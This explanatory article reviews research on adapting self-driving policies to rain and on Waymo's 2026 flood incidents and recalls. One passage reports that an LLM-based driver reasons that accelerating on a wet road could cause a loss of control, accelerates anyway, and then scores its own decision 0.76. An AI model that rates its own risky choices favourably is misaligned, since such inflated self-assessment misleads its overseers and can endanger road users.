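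The choice of task can determine whether adapting helps or hurts. In the maze, Hansen and colleagues tried both guessing the action and guessing how far an image had been rotated. Under new lighting, adapting with the rotation task raised the score from −84 to 312, but adapting with the action task lowered it from 239 to −460. The action task also made results worse with new walls, floors and ceilings. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the rotation task suits understanding a scene and the action task suits controlling a body. Driving requires both, so an engineer could easily choose a task that makes a working policy drive badly.

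They also tested changes in dynamics, which studies of visual adaptation often leave out. A real arm had to push a cube across a patterned cloth that greatly increased friction, and adaptation raised its success rate from 64% to 88% over 25 runs. In simulation, with several physical properties changed at once, the success rate rose from 48% to 76%. These results are encouraging for a car whose grip has changed, but rain reduces friction, while the cloth increased it. A car that brakes too late may also be unable to correct its mistake, as the arm could after a poor push.

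### Recognising the weather and changing speed

In *Self-Adaptive Driving in Nonstationary Environments through Conjectural Online Lookahead Adaptation*, Li, Lei and Zhu (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a lane-keeping policy in the CARLA simulator at a cloudy, dry noon. They found that it did not generalize to medium rain. They attribute this to the policy following the solid yellow lines, which were barely visible in the rain. A policy trained in rain did not generalize to dry weather either.

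Their remedy starts from a base policy trained in both conditions, so its results do not show how well a clear-weather policy can adapt. A separate network estimates the probability $f$ that the current image shows rain. The car combines this with its previous belief $b$:

$$b_t(\text{rain})=\frac{b_{t-1}(\text{rain})\,f(\text{rain})}{b_{t-1}(\text{rain})\,f(\text{rain})+b_{t-1}(\text{cloud})\,f(\text{cloud})}$$

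If the belief in rain starts at 20% and three images in a row each indicate rain with 80% probability, the belief rises to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. One odd image therefore has less effect than a run of similar ones. Using this belief instead of the latest image alone raised the average return from 122 to 152, even though it identified the weather correctly only slightly more often (91.2% of the time, compared with 90.4%).

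The formula does not account for changes in the weather. After five seconds of such images, at 20 a second, the car would need another five seconds of equally clear images of dry weather to return to its starting estimate.

At each step, the method also adjusts the policy to do well over the next half second. It cannot try out future actions, so it uses drives stored during training. Let $g_{\text{rain}}$ and $g_{\text{cloud}}$ be the changes to the policy's weights that would have raised the reward in each kind of weather. The car follows a mixture,

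$$g=b_t(\text{rain})\,g_{\text{rain}}+b_t(\text{cloud})\,g_{\text{cloud}}$$

with a limit on how far the adjusted policy may move from the base policy. The rain adjustment made the car drive more slowly and the cloud adjustment made it drive faster, whatever the actual weather was. The benefit therefore depends on identifying the weather correctly.

In changing weather, the method beat the base policy and two other ways of adapting, and came close to a reference driver that used the simulator's actual future. Its average return was 160, almost the same as in steady cloud (159), but in steady medium rain it was −146. This gap is hard to explain, because rain falls for about two-fifths of the changing-weather cycle and the base policy had trained in rain.

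The car's belief covers only cloud and medium rain, and the car treats any other weather as a mixture of the two. In violent rain, it could become almost certain of "rain" and apply what it had learned in much milder conditions. CARLA's rain also leaves grip unchanged, so the car had learned to slow down for poor visibility but not for longer braking distances.

### Feedback in the prompt

In *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, a language model makes the driving decisions. Once a second, it receives camera images and a text that lists the car's lane, position and speed, the nearby vehicles and the weather. It chooses to accelerate, slow down, change lane left or right, or carry on, and a separate planner turns the choice into a path. The model also scores each decision for safety, efficiency and comfort. Its earlier decisions and scores stay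 in the prompt to guide later ones.

The test's own safety score is 1 if the time until a possible collision stays above a threshold, and falls in proportion below it. These are the scores on a highway junction in CARLA, with and without the record of past decisions:

| Weather | Normal traffic, without | Normal traffic, with | Triple traffic, without | Triple traffic, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
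| Clear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Slightly bad | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Moderately bad | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Severe | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

In severe weather and triple traffic, the method raised the safety score from 0.37 to 1.00. But the score without it was even lower in clear weather, at 0.07, so the method seems to have helped with dense traffic more than with rain. In normal traffic, severe weather lowered the score without the method by only 0.02. At a four-way intersection in another town, in normal traffic, the method helped about as much in clear weather as in severe weather.

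The driver receives a text description that removes much of the difficulty of rain. The description gives positions to the millimetre and, in one example, says that the weather is slightly foggy and rainy and the roads are a little wet. A real car would have to work this out through a wet lens. The paper describes the driver as having learned only in clear weather and light traffic, but a general language model has almost certainly been trained on text about driving in rain. In the same example, it reasons that accelerating too fast on a wet road could mean losing control, then accelerates and gives itself a score of 0.76. An overconfident driver could keep rewarding its own mistakes this way.

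### Why not practise on the wet road?

None of these methods relies on the car crashing to learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning might, and Filos and colleagues point out that trial and error offers little or no guarantee of safety during training. Suppose braking late on a wet road has a 20% chance of causing a crash. A car has a 33% chance of braking late five times in a row without crashing, and the rewards would then make it more likely to brake late again. If 1,000 cars each braked late once before sharing what they had learned, about 200 would crash.

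Near misses can provide a warning without a collision, as the time-to-collision score does. They are risky to collect because a small error in estimating friction can turn one into a crash. Practice on a watered track or in a simulator with realistic grip is much safer, but it has to happen before the storm.

Filos and colleagues propose asking a human instead. When the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, their adaptive planner requests a demonstration and learns from it. In CARNOVEL, the simulator's autopilot gave the demonstrations in place of a human, and success on the hardest tasks rose as their number increased from zero to three. The planner may also forget earlier skills as it learns new ones, a problem they leave open. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it needs the other option they mention, a safe default.

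### Deciding not to drive

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. It can specify types of road, areas, speeds, times of day and weather. For example, a company might allow light rain everywhere but exclude fast roads that tend to flood during a storm. The car should not start a trip outside these limits. If conditions exceed them during a trip, it needs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop where a crash is least likely, such as on the shoulder or in a car park.

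Water complicates such a manoeuvre because it may be deeper on the shoulder than in the lane and may hide the kerb. The car also has to recognise the water early. At 64 km/h on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, it needs about 41 metres to brake to a stop, plus another 9 if it takes half a second to react.

A car can detect floodwater and still drive into it, as an accident in San Antonio, Texas, showed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

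Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to the filing, they "may slow but not stop" for floodwater on faster roads. On the day of the accident, Waymo had narrowed the system's operational design domain, which the filing calls its approved scope of operation. It used weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from places where they might encounter flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy.

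Despite the interim measures, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The next day Waymo said it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service was already paused.

In San Francisco, cars that stopped caused a different problem by blocking traffic. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded part of Oak Street, and a Waymo car halted in front of the water, blocking one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026) lists a second car, disabled at another junction, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Stopping may have protected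 the cars, but it also delayed the vehicles behind them, which could include an ambulance.

Waymo suspended its service at about 11 a.m. The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The Machine Record reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause. Some cars were still on the road when the streets flooded.

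These events are not evidence about how reinforcement learning performs in rain. Waymo lists reinforcement learning among several training methods, but the accounts of the floods do not specify which part of the system controlled whether the cars continued or stopped, or how that part was trained. The space for the cause in the recall filing is blank. There is also no reason to think that these cars had trained only in clear weather.

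Two other official actions that month were unrelated to water. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways the day before the flooding, after incidents involving a construction zone and a police blockade. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

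Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November and citing forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). It had also paused service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash-flood warning (Small, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*, 2025). An early pause means no car has to recognise a flood or find a safe place to stop.

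Suspending service across a whole region is practical when severe storms are rare. In a city with a months-long monsoon, it could keep the cars parked for much of the season. A narrower rule would close particular streets for an hour or two, but it needs local weather measurements. Waymo (2022) explains that weather stations are typically at airports, and that conditions can differ even between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. One station it describes is on a 3,553-foot mountain, above most of the area's clouds.
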